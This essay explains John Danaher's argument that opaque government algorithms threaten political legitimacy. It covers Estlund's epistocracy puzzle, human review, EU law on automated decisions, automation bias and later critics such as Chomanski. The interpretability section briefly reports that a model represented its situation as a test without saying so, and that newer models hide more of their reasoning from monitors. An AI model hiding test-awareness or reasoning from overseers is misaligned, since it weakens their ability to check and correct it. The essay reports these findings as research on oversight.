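# Danaher's Threat of Algocracy and the Legitimacy of Public Decisions

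## The 2016 argument and the ideas behind it

Algocracy is a system of governance in which computer algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in decisions. Modest examples include a tax agency that lets software choose whom to audit and a court that relies on a program's forecast of who will reoffend. The philosopher John Danaher thinks such systems can do a great deal of good, but in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) he argued that a government that relies on algorithms people cannot understand loses some of its right to rule, even when the decisions are good. He found blocking the systems neither practical nor clearly desirable, and he ended the paper unsure whether people could live with them on acceptable terms.

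Danaher worked out an early version of the argument in a 2014 blog post, *Rule by Algorithm*. He was responding to the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who had warned a few months earlier that the mining of personal data by governments and companies threatened democracy. For the full version in the 2016 article, Danaher borrowed from political philosophy, where David Estlund had spent two decades on a related question: if some people know better than others what a state should do, why shouldn't they rule?

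### Legitimacy

Danaher uses "legitimacy" to mean the moral property that a coercive public decision procedure must have to exercise rightful authority over people. A government can therefore lack legitimacy despite wide public trust, or have it despite being hated.

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, distinguishes authority from legitimacy. A state has authority when its commands can create moral duties. It has legitimacy when the process that produced those commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. For example, the state lacks authority if its tax demand creates no moral duty to pay, and it lacks legitimacy if it does wrong by jailing you for not paying. Danaher conflates the two, but this matters little here because he is concerned with coercion and the process leading up to it.

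Instrumentalists hold that a procedure is more legitimate the better it achieves good consequences, such as less crime or greater well-being. Proceduralists reply that people rarely know the ideal outcome in advance, so they look for virtues in the procedure itself, such as whether the people it affects can follow what is going on and contribute. Danaher doubts that anyone is a pure instrumentalist. He holds a mixed view, which counts both consequences and procedural virtues, and gives two reasons for it.

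Danaher gives two reasons for a mixed view, on which both outcomes and procedure matter to legitimacy. The first is that either pure view has odd implications. If only outcomes mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. A purely procedural view would accept a process that reliably led to bad decisions, as long as it treated everyone with respect and let them take part. His other reason is that nobody can draw a very sharp line between outcome and procedure. A witness's lasting suffering could be seen as a flaw in how the court gathered evidence or as one of the results to weigh. An instrumentalist has to decide which it is, whereas on the mixed view the suffering counts either way.

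Estlund gives an example that supports the same point. Flipping a coin between two candidates is perfectly fair, in that everyone has the same zero chance of changing the result, and it is much cheaper than an election. Hardly anyone would accept it, because people seem to want a procedure with at least some tendency to get things right. His model is the jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is mistaken, partly because trials are a decent way of finding out who is guilty. Estlund concludes that democracy can have authority without being the most accurate procedure available. It has to be better than chance, and the best at finding right answers among the procedures that people could generally accept. A method could therefore be more accurate than democracy and still lack authority because it isn't one that people could generally accept.

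### Estlund's puzzle about rule by those who know best

Estlund's name for rule by those who know best is epistocracy. He does not favour it. He sets out the case for it because he thinks anyone who cares about the quality of decisions is at risk of having to accept it. In Danaher's version the case runs like this:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, against which to judge whether a public decision procedure is legitimate.
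2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of those outcomes than the rest.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the authority to decide.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority sits with an elite of knowers.

Many democrats would like to reject one of the first two steps. In his 1993 essay *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund argues that this is harder than it looks. Anyone who says that no political claim is true, or that nobody knows which ones are, rests the case against authoritarian rule on a deep philosophical claim that will always be disputed. Appealing to the moral equality of persons does not help either, because people of equal worth can differ in wisdom, and most readers can think of someone whose political judgement they consider much worse than average.

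Estlund attacks the move from knowledge to power instead. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy and replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may operate because the patient consents, and expertise alone would not be enough. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund requires a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. "Qualified" excludes the vicious and the crazy but includes many people who are merely mistaken, and some of them will reasonably doubt that the supposed experts are experts. In the 1993 essay he asks, "Who will know the knowers?", and contrasts politics with car repair. You can pick out the better mechanic without knowing anything about engines, because you can tell whether the car runs. But people disagree about the aims of politics, so citizens have no comparable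 check on a political expert.

Danaher takes from this a requirement of non-opacity, meaning that the reasons behind a procedure must be accessible and comprehensible to the people it affects. This shifts Estlund's emphasis from acceptability to comprehension. People can accept a procedure without understanding it, and with algorithms they plausibly will. Taxpayers might be content with an audit program that nobody can follow because it has a good record of finding unpaid tax, which an inspector can confirm afterwards. Doubts about who the experts are carry less weight against such a system than against a philosopher-king, so Danaher needs comprehension as a separate requirement. He points out that many other theorists insist on rational acceptability to those affected, or on participation and deliberation, but he does not argue for the comprehension requirement at length, and later critics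 question how strong it can be.

Danaher had to make one more adjustment before the puzzle could apply to software. Estlund writes as though the knowers were a stable class of generally superior people. Danaher follows the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in thinking this too narrow. A group may know best only on one kind of question, only for a short time, or only as a group, as a large jury can be more reliable than any juror on it. On this broader account, a democracy becomes an epistocracy by favouring some decision-makers because they are thought to know better. The favoured party need not be a ruling class, and Danaher next extends the account to computer systems.

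The broader account also explains how opacity can arise. Experts may know more than they can put into words, or have reasons they cannot make clear to the public. A group's reliability may come from some feature of its composition that no member could describe. People who once had good grounds for deferring to a group may forget those grounds and keep deferring. Danaher expects all of these problems to be worse with machines.

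### What Danaher means by algocracy

The word "algocracy" came from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who used it in studying labour migration. Aneesh distinguished ways of organising people by what structures and constrains their behaviour: prices in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. Real institutions mix these forms, which matters to Danaher because he is concerned with ordinary legal bureaucracies that have algorithms built into them.

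Danaher defines algocracy as a system that uses algorithms to collect, collate and organise the data behind decisions, and to help process and communicate that data. The algorithms thereby shape how officials deal with the data, with one another and with the public. He does not mean that machines seize power and pursue their own interests, nor does he intend the word as an insult; "democracy" has the same ending. His later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, argues for a broader conception, on which algorithmic governance can liberate people as well as enslave them.

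Danaher worries most about data mining, the search for useful patterns in very large datasets. Analysts can use it to detect past events, such as fraud in financial records, or to predict future ones, such as who will commit a crime. They can specify the pattern they want or let the algorithm find one. Much of the later argument relies on a distinction Danaher takes from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, between interpretable and non-interpretable systems. An interpretable system uses factors that someone could reduce to "a human language explanation", while the factors in a non-interpretable system are too complex for that.

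Danaher takes his political picture from Morozov, who describes a world in which phones and smart glasses warn people against unhealthy or unwise choices. People hand over their data in return for slimmer waistlines and cleaner air, but never learn why the system advises what it does. Morozov called the result "invisible barbed wire". Danaher accepts the diagnosis but thinks that Morozov, like most writers at the time, framed it too much in terms of privacy. He separates two concerns, hiddenness and opacity. Hiddenness is the covert collection and use of personal data. This concern lay behind the European Court of Justice's April 2014 judgment striking down a directive that made telecoms operators store customer data for up to two years. Opacity is the inaccessibility of a system's workings to human understanding. A tax agency could eliminate hiddenness by getting every citizen's informed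 consent to the use of their data, and still run a model that no citizen could understand.

### The argument, in a tax office and a warehouse

Danaher's argument starts from the normative premise that legitimate decision procedures must let people participate in them and understand them. Its factual premise is that increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits both. Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

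Read literally, the normative premise states a necessary condition for legitimacy, so no amount of accuracy could make up for failing to meet it. The mixed view of legitimacy suggests a weaker reading, in which failing to meet it is a procedural loss to be weighed against gains elsewhere. Danaher's own talk of trade-offs fits the weaker reading better. Both readings support the claim that there is a "threat", but on the weaker one, much more weighing is needed to show that a particular opaque system is illegitimate all things considered.

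Danaher's example of tax enforcement shows how the factual premise is supposed to work. He adapts three categories from the debate over military drones. With a human *in* the loop, the software picks targets for audit only when an official asks it to. With a human *on* the loop, it sorts through financial data continuously and issues recommendations by itself, or even arrest warrants and court summonses, while officials choose whether to act on them. With humans *out* of the loop, the machines do everything. (The middle category is gentler here than in the case of weapons, where a robot on the loop can fire unless somebody stops it.)

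Participation can shrink even when humans stay in the loop. The loop categories describe who acts, but someone with the power to act may not understand the system's reasons, which is the concern of Zarsky's distinction between interpretable and non-interpretable models. Suppose the system flags a restaurant owner for an audit, and an official has full power to throw the case out. If the model is interpretable, the official can see that the restaurant reports far lower takings than its purchases of food imply, and she may know of an innocent reason. If the model is non-interpretable, she has only a name and a score. She can still throw the case out, but only on a hunch, and the system was presumably brought in because it does better than hunches. The owner is no better placed to contest the decision. So the factual premise could remain true even if an official had to sign off every audit.

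The other illustration in the article comes from Amazon. People have usually stocked warehouses in ways anyone could follow, with books in one place and kitchen appliances in another. Under what Amazon calls chaotic storage, staff give each incoming item a barcode and an algorithm assigns it to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated goods sit side by side. The system wastes less and moves stock faster. A worker filling an order cannot find anything without the system and has to follow the route that another algorithm plots.

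The warehouse case shows, as Danaher intends, that people can understand and endorse what a system is for while depending on it completely for how it works. It is a limited model of an illegitimate public decision, because a warehouse operator claims no right to citizens' obedience and owes no one a justification for where a kettle is stored. The workers' incomprehension is also of a different kind. They could easily understand the storage rule, roughly "put it where there is room", but there are too many items for them to track, whereas a taxpayer faced with a learned model may be unable to discover the rule at all. Danaher grants that the warehouse is not completely opaque, and presents it as a small instance of something that could happen in government "on a much larger and more invidious scale", with agencies starting from systems they can easily follow, adding to them, and ending up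 deferring to ones they cannot. This is a forecast about institutions, and the warehouse is an analogy that provides little evidence for it.

### How much people would have to understand

A defender of the tax system might say that citizens already understand enough, because they know it is designed to find the people most likely to be evading tax. On this view, they don't need to know which factors it uses to select them.

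Danaher replies that respect for the moral equality of citizens rules this out. He argues that a state may not coerce people just because it assures them that its system tends to reach good outcomes. They must be able to scrutinise and dispute the factors that enable it to do so, though he adds that this does not demand an extremely fine-grained understanding. In the restaurant case, then, "you looked like an evader" is too little, and a printout of every parameter in the model is more than anyone needs. The owner needs an account of what counted against her that is detailed enough for her to dispute. Danaher does not say how much detail that requires, which is the main thing an agency trying to comply would need to know.

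Danaher accepts that engineers may in principle be able to build systems that meet such a standard, but he gives three reasons why this is very difficult in practice.

Secrecy is the most familiar source of opacity. Companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets, and agencies keep theirs secret so that people cannot game them. Secrecy differs from the other sources because a secret formula may be simple to understand once published. Legislators could require publication, though Danaher warns against underestimating the commercial and governmental interests opposed to it.

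Machine learning algorithms derive their own rules from large datasets, and their makers often cannot say exactly why an algorithm produces a given output. With older systems, programmers wrote the rules themselves and could in principle read them back. Danaher noted in 2016 that researchers were working on more interpretable methods and that these seemed to involve trade-offs.

The last cause is the way systems interact. Teams of coders write new algorithms on top of old ones, using components that other people built, and the useful output comes from the combined system. A person who understood every part might still find it impractical to work out why the system flagged one taxpayer. Neither progress on machine learning nor a transparency law would remove this difficulty.

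### Where interpretability stands now

Machine learning has changed the most of the three causes since Danaher wrote. His examples were product recommendations and IBM's Watson. The hardest cases today are large language models, and researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to explain what happens inside them. Their most ambitious aim was to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable components and showing how these combine to produce behaviour.

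Two leading teams have moved away from that aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on December 3 that Anthropic's team had made a similar change over the past year and now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that an easier way to understand models may be disappearing. Developers can often learn what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

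Researchers have had more success in translating a model's internal states into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe in text the numbers that another model computes, and a third to reconstruct the numbers from the text. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have carried much of the information. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. However, the training does not directly reward faithful explanations, which matters more in politics than in debugging. An engineer can check a doubtful explanation by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, but a taxpayer who receives a fluent but inaccurate account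 of why she was chosen is arguably worse off than one who receives none. Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's internal states directly because models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

Cammarata takes a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire. He argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled, and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised coverage in MIT Technology Review.

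Danaher's second cause still holds for the largest models, but it may not hold for every government system. A model that scores tax returns can be far smaller than a language model, and Danaher himself cites work on interpretable models for predicting reoffending, so the opacity of some public decisions may be an agency's choice. He also notes in a footnote that when specialists call a model interpretable, they usually mean that suitably trained colleagues can interpret it, which is not enough for political purposes. This point would hold even if Cammarata turned out to be right.

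### Whether the programmers are the real rulers

The other doubt Danaher takes up is that talk of a threat from algorithms may just distract from the people behind them. Somebody designed the warehouse system, and Amazon's managers chose efficiency as its goal. In government, politicians would give a specification to programmers, who would turn "crime reduction" or "well-being" into code.

Danaher has two answers. First, the systems may outgrow their designers' understanding, in which case the designers are not fully in charge either. Second, where the designers do remain in charge, citizens are again subject to an epistocracy, a small group that holds power because of its superior knowledge.

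The second answer concedes that in many actual cases the trouble may be an old one, unaccountable experts, with software as their instrument. How far this is true of a given system depends on how opaque it is to the people who built it, which will differ between a spreadsheet-like scoring rule and a large neural network. That opacity also affects what would count as a remedy. A legislature can summon the designers and make them explain the system, but this will achieve little if they don't understand it themselves.

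## Resistance and accommodation: the options and how they have fared

Danaher considers two responses to the threat that opaque systems may pose to a government's legitimacy. The first is resistance, which means blocking or dismantling algocratic systems. Morozov recommends something close to this, since he wants citizens to treat the matter as a political fight and to sabotage the system. Danaher argues against resistance. The second is accommodation, which means keeping the systems while preserving meaningful human participation. Danaher considers four ways of doing this and finds serious faults in all of them.

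### The case against resistance

Danaher's case against resistance is partly practical. Algocratic systems use data from phones and other devices that people need for work and daily life, and the devices are so common that people stop noticing what else others could do with the data. Danaher expects this to get worse as the devices shrink. That makes it hard to cut off the supply of data, but a revenue agency still has to choose to acquire an audit model, and a legislature could refuse to fund one even if the devices are everywhere.

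Danaher puts more weight on what people would lose without these systems. Revenue agencies are short of staff, and their officials often miss connections between separate sets of financial records. Software can search those records continuously, and uncollected tax means worse public services. Smart electricity grids also rely on data mining, and they make better use of renewable energy. He cites research showing that algorithms predict better than human experts in certain fields. Anyone who gives outcomes some weight in judging legitimacy, as his mixed view does, has a reason to keep such systems.

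The systems may also be fairer. Zarsky argues that officials bring implicit biases to choosing whom to search or investigate, and that software protects minorities by limiting officials' discretion. He also suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that would rather have biased humans in charge because the bias favours it. Danaher does not endorse this. Bias can enter at any point as programmers translate a task into steps and the steps into code. But he thinks conscientious designers might filter some of it out, so the systems could still be fairer.

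These points count against resisting opaque systems everywhere, but much less against resisting them in particular areas. A parliament could accept an opaque system for balancing an electricity grid and forbid one for sentencing criminals. The loss from forbidding an opaque system also depends on the alternative. If an interpretable model would find nearly as many tax evaders, the opaque one adds little. Danaher allows for selective resistance, because he describes his first accommodation, human review, as straddling the boundary with resistance. A strict right to review would in effect ban any system that nobody could review.

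### Human review

Danaher discusses a proposal by Citron and Pasquale to have regulators oversee credit-scoring algorithms and to let the public see how they work. Crawford and Schultz proposed a broader set of rights. People would learn when a system had targeted them, get a hearing where they could examine the evidence and the algorithm's logic, and be able to appeal to an impartial adjudicator such as a court.

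Danaher thinks review faces a dilemma. If the system is opaque, the reviewer has little to examine except its output. If it is interpretable, ordinary citizens and judges will still need experts to interpret it, and will rarely feel confident enough to contradict them, so epistocracy replaces algocracy. The law could require interpretable systems, but this requirement might reduce accuracy and would be hard to impose once opaque systems were established.

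The worry about experts seems the weaker half of the dilemma. Governments and courts already depend on experts, as Danaher admits. He replies that this is a compromise we should escape if we can, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. But lawyers can cross-examine an expert witness and call another expert to disagree, and she only advises, whereas Estlund's knowers have the authority to decide.

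The worry about opacity is harder to answer, but *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) offers a way around part of it. It borrows from English administrative law, under which courts examine how a public body reached its decision. An agency would keep records of why it commissioned a system, what data it trained the model on, how it tested the model, how staff used the output and what happened afterwards. A court could then find that the agency had used unsuitable data or had never checked for errors, without anyone having to explain how the model produced a particular score.

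This makes it possible to review an opaque system, but it does not give the restaurant owner what Danaher thinks the state owes her. She could learn that the agency had followed a sound process and still not know what counted against her. This does not worry Cobbe and colleagues, who doubt that the public should have to understand the models at all, partly because people often have little real choice about submitting to them. Danaher draws the opposite conclusion from this lack of choice, because he thinks coercion creates the demand for a justification.

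### What European law requires

The European Union already had a rule on human review when Danaher wrote. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of data about such things as their creditworthiness or conduct. It made exceptions for certain contracts and for decisions authorised by law, provided that the law protected people's interests in other ways.

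The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in 2018, has a similar rule in Article 22. It lets an organisation make solely automated decisions when a contract makes this necessary, when the person explicitly consents or when a law authorises it. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect the person.

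The last exception matters most for Danaher's argument because governments act under laws. A recital to the GDPR, reproduced in the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Under the recital, safeguards should in any case include human intervention and an explanation, but recitals guide how a law is interpreted and are not binding by themselves.

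The word "solely" leaves another gap, because an organisation could try to escape the rule by having a person sign off each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen*, often called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court hearing the case saw that, on this argument, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

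According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it a determining role. The case concerned a private company, but the reasoning plausibly extends to a public office whose staff nearly always follow a score. The test is how far the score determines the outcome, which is close to Danaher's point that an official with the power to override a score may have no basis for doing so.

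In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the CJEU considered how much an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit standing too low. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

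This partly fills a gap that Danaher left when he asked for more than a general rationale without saying how much more. The tax agency might tell the restaurant owner that it would not have selected her if her reported takings had been a fifth higher. Engineers can often work out such an answer by varying the inputs to a model, even when they cannot explain how the model works. The owner could then show that the takings figure was wrong, or that it was low because she had closed for repairs. She would still not know whether low takings are a good sign of evasion, so she could dispute her own case more easily than the policy behind it.

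An organisation can no longer refuse disclosure simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the details it claims are secret to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This improves on SCHUFA's flat refusal, but the person must still trust an official's judgement about whatever stays secret, so Danaher's worry about dependence on experts still applies.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, goes further on paper. Article 14 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 86 (on the Commission's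 *Article 86* page) gives people significantly affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement, migration and access to public services. For systems in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had still not appointed these authorities.

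Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so under the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how useful it is before then. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Danaher's tax office may fall outside both articles anyway, because under recital 59 of the Act, systems used in tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

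For now, people have to rely mainly on the GDPR, which may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, would abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), after the AI Act changes took effect in July.

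### Whether reviewers catch errors

A right to human review offers little protection if the reviewers approve whatever the machine recommends. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for this kind of deference in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had only the instruments, and others also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, the people using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it in about 65% of cases, even though accurate instruments showed that it was wrong.

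De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found better results in a public agency, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They studied a child-maltreatment hotline whose staff saw a risk score for each case when deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores, which the researchers could compare with the scores it should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

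The hotline workers were professionals who had information about each case beyond the score, which probably helped. A tax official with only a name and a number would have less information. But the flight participants also had independent information, and many of them ignored it, so access to evidence is not enough. Neither study tested the case that troubles Danaher most, in which the system is usually better than its reviewer and nobody can see its reasons. In that case, a reviewer would probably make the decisions worse by overriding the system often, and would add little by doing so rarely.

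Telling reviewers about automation bias may not help much, because an official with two minutes per case may understand the bias and still have no time to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

### Enhancing people and watching the authorities

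If review is difficult because most people need experts, one remedy is to make people more capable. Danaher had already proposed this in a 2013 paper on "epistemic enhancement", meaning biomedical interventions, such as drugs or brain implants, that improve people's ability to acquire knowledge. The idea covers moral as well as factual knowledge, so it might reduce the implicit biases that Zarsky worries about. Officials could then stay involved without making the system less fair.

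In 2016 Danaher rejects enhancement as a solution on its own. He borrows Nicholas Agar's distinction between modest enhancement, which takes people up to or slightly past the current limits of human ability, and radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. If everyone could reason as well as today's best statisticians, the gap between citizens and experts would shrink. But people would still be unable to follow a non-interpretable system that draws on billions of data points, because even those statisticians cannot follow one.

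Sousveillance, or watching from below, requires less biological change. Citizens use cameras and wearable devices to record the authorities that record them. Its leading advocate, Steve Mann, argues that people could challenge unfair treatment by an institution with documentary evidence as well as testimony, especially if freedom of information laws also gave them access to its internal rules.

Danaher objects that the recording devices used in sousveillance collect data but do not explain it. The restaurant owner could film the auditor and keep every receipt, which would help if the agency had her figures wrong, but no recording would show why the model picked her. Sousveillance works best against officials who make the decisions themselves and might lie about them.

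### Partnership with personal algorithms

The owner might do better with an algorithm of her own. Danaher imagines everyone having a private AI assistant that helps them understand the systems affecting their lives. He took the idea from economists and technologists who saw partnerships between humans and computers as a way for people to stay employable, and who often cited chess as an example. Computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, but Danaher reports that by the time he wrote, teams of humans and computers played better than either did alone.

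Danaher has three objections to this. Data mining mostly benefits those who control large datasets, such as governments and big companies. Most people cannot build their own assistants, so they would depend on the experts who can. And partnership may encourage deference. The best chess teams were not the ones whose humans understood the game best, and a top-ranked player could even be a handicap because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. People who relied on such assistants might receive good advice but no longer shape their own lives.

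The chess example supports the optimists less than it once did. Engines have become so strong that a human who overrules one will usually make the move worse. In correspondence chess, which allows engines and gives players days to think, most top-level games now end in draws, and a human partner can add little. If the aim is to win, this strengthens the objection about deference. But chess players also use engines to find out why a move was bad, and many understand the game better as a result. That use is more relevant to Danaher's purposes because he wants citizens to understand decisions, and they can do that without outperforming the system that made them.

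Personal assistants roughly like those he imagined now exist. In 2026, AI companies launched consumer agents that can act through a user's email and other accounts. These agents only partly meet his objection about data. An agent could read the restaurant owner's audit notice, check it against her books, look up the law and draft a reply, which is a large gain for someone who cannot afford an accountant. But it would not have access to the agency's model or its records on other taxpayers, so without an explanation from the agency it could only guess why the model flagged her. The right to an explanation that the CJEU recognised in the Dun & Bradstreet case would give the agent some of the missing information.

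Dependence on experts remains, in a milder form. The owner did not build her agent and cannot easily check its work, though she can ask a rival company's agent the same question, or download a model and run it herself. Deference may be a bigger problem than it was in 2016, because an agent can now act as well as advise. If she tells it to deal with the audit, it might win her case without her learning what the case was about. She could also use it to question the agency's reasons one by one, but the product does not ensure that she will.

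A philosopher might object that the agent's understanding of the audit could count as the owner's. According to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, a person's mental processes can extend into the tools they use, much as an email archive can serve as part of someone's memory. Danaher answers that the thesis is too controversial to support a solution to a serious political problem, and that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding in any case. Someone who uses a calculator, for example, does not consciously follow the steps of the calculation.

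The calculator example may help his opponents more than he intends. People who use a calculator know what they entered and roughly what a sensible answer would be, and few would call a tax bill illegitimate because an official used one to calculate it. So citizens may not need to follow every operation consciously, but they do need to grasp the reasons, and an agent that did not disclose them would leave its user understanding no more than before.

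The most extreme form of partnership would integrate computers into the brain, through neural prosthetics or by uploading minds. Danaher calls this highly speculative. He also objects that an uploaded person with an ordinary human mind would understand the tax model no better than before. To understand it, everyone might have to merge with the systems that govern them. People might then no longer be separate individuals, in which case there would be nobody whose participation the state had to respect.

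### Review plus enhancement

Danaher thinks the most viable solution may be to combine review with enhancement, because each could make up for what the other lacks. The law would limit governments to systems that the most capable humans could understand, which would rule out opaque ones. Enhancement would bring everyone else up to that level, so no small group of experts would have to interpret the systems that remain.

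Danaher remains pessimistic about enhancement. The enhancement technologies of 2016 had modest and poorly understood effects, and better ones might come too late or reach only the rich. Even enhanced citizens would need a large programme of public education, since people with better memories would still have to learn how a tax model works. And if interacting systems become too complex for their builders to understand, raising everyone to the level of the best experts will not be enough. He concedes that societies may have to accept some loss of participation in exchange for other benefits, but says they should first be sure they can live with it.

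Danaher expected the legal half to be relatively easy and the enhancement half much more uncertain. The reverse has partly happened. His idea of enhancement can include partnership with machines, and consumers can already get AI assistants, while the EU has postponed its main rule on human oversight until the end of 2027.

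## Critics and attempts to repair the argument, 2019 to 2025

Danaher looked for remedies because he accepted his argument's premise that legitimate procedures must allow participation and comprehension. Later philosophers have asked whether that premise is true. Some think it demands more of algorithms than anyone demands of human officials. Others share Danaher's worry but think he misplaced it.

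### What it costs to understand

In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Bartek Chomanski (2022) restates Danaher's argument as three claims: algorithms are opaque, opacity prevents comprehension and informed participation, and without these a government's decisions cannot be legitimate. Chomanski calls the last claim the strong comprehensibility condition and thinks it is the only one open to challenge. The first is open to challenge too, since some of the algorithms that governments use are simple enough to read. But he is right that the strong condition demands a lot. He suggests replacing it with a weak condition, under which legitimacy is a matter of degree and a lack of comprehension and informed participation is a prima facie reason to think a decision less legitimate. A government that wants to use an opaque system must then justify doing so, and it might succeed.

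Even the weak condition rules out some procedures. Chomanski imagines a city called Springfield, whose charter requires a public consultation before the council changes the law. The council advertises the meeting widely and lets anyone attend, but holds it in a place that people can reach only by helicopter. This is unfair to the poor. Chomanski thinks it would be wrong even if everyone had the same income, unless they could all easily afford the trip, because a city needs a very good reason to make participation expensive.

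Learning to follow an algorithm probably costs more than a helicopter ride to the Springfield meeting, so an agency cannot defend its system just by saying that someone with the right training could understand it. If the meeting is about poverty relief, the people most affected are also the least able to attend. Chomanski expects that when governments use algorithms on marginalised communities, the people most affected will likewise be the least able to understand them. He concludes that governments have a presumptive duty not to use such systems unless the people most likely to be affected are in a position to understand the basis of the decisions.

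The helicopter case leaves out delegation. Springfield's residents could pool their money and send one person, much as taxpayers who cannot understand the tax code hire an accountant or rely on journalists and members of parliament. Tax law would fail Chomanski's test if everyone had to master it personally. His point about inequality still holds, because poor people find it harder to pay an accountant, but the remedy may be legal aid rather than teaching people machine learning.

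Besides money, voters' incentives are an obstacle. A single vote rarely changes anything, so voters gain little by studying policy, and research that Chomanski cites suggests that they rationally stay ignorant. This is probably why participation did not rise when some cities tried to involve residents in planning through mapping software. Most voters also don't expect to face a child-abuse investigation or pre-trial detention, so they have even less reason to study the software behind those decisions. Education programmes could target the communities that do face them. If everybody else voted at random, their mistakes would cancel out and the informed minority would prevail, but Chomanski warns that uninformed people may all err in the same direction.

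### Queen Oona and her sage

Chomanski then turns from citizens to officials, with a series of stories in which Queen Oona tries you for a crime. The ideal Oona weighs the evidence carefully and explains her reasons clearly and truthfully. A more realistic Oona wants to please the nobles, and she is harsher when she is hungry, when her polo team has unexpectedly lost or when the defendant is unattractive. Chomanski bases this harshness on studies of real judges.

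In the next story, Oona has a court sage who looks at the same evidence and gives a verdict and a level of confidence, but never any reasons. Trustworthy auditors find that Oona is more accurate with this advice than without it, and she still makes the final decision. Chomanski considers this a clear improvement. The arrangement closely resembles a judge consulting an opaque risk score.

With experience, Oona then develops a knack that makes her much more accurate, though she sometimes cannot say why a verdict feels right. Chomanski expects his readers to welcome this too. In the last story she has no such knack, and the auditors find that the sage would do better alone, so she follows the sage whenever they disagree. She is now as accurate as the Oona with the knack, and just as unable to explain some of her verdicts. Chomanski argues that anyone who accepts Oona relying on her knack should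 accept her deferring to the sage, and should perhaps also accept officials who defer to a more accurate machine.

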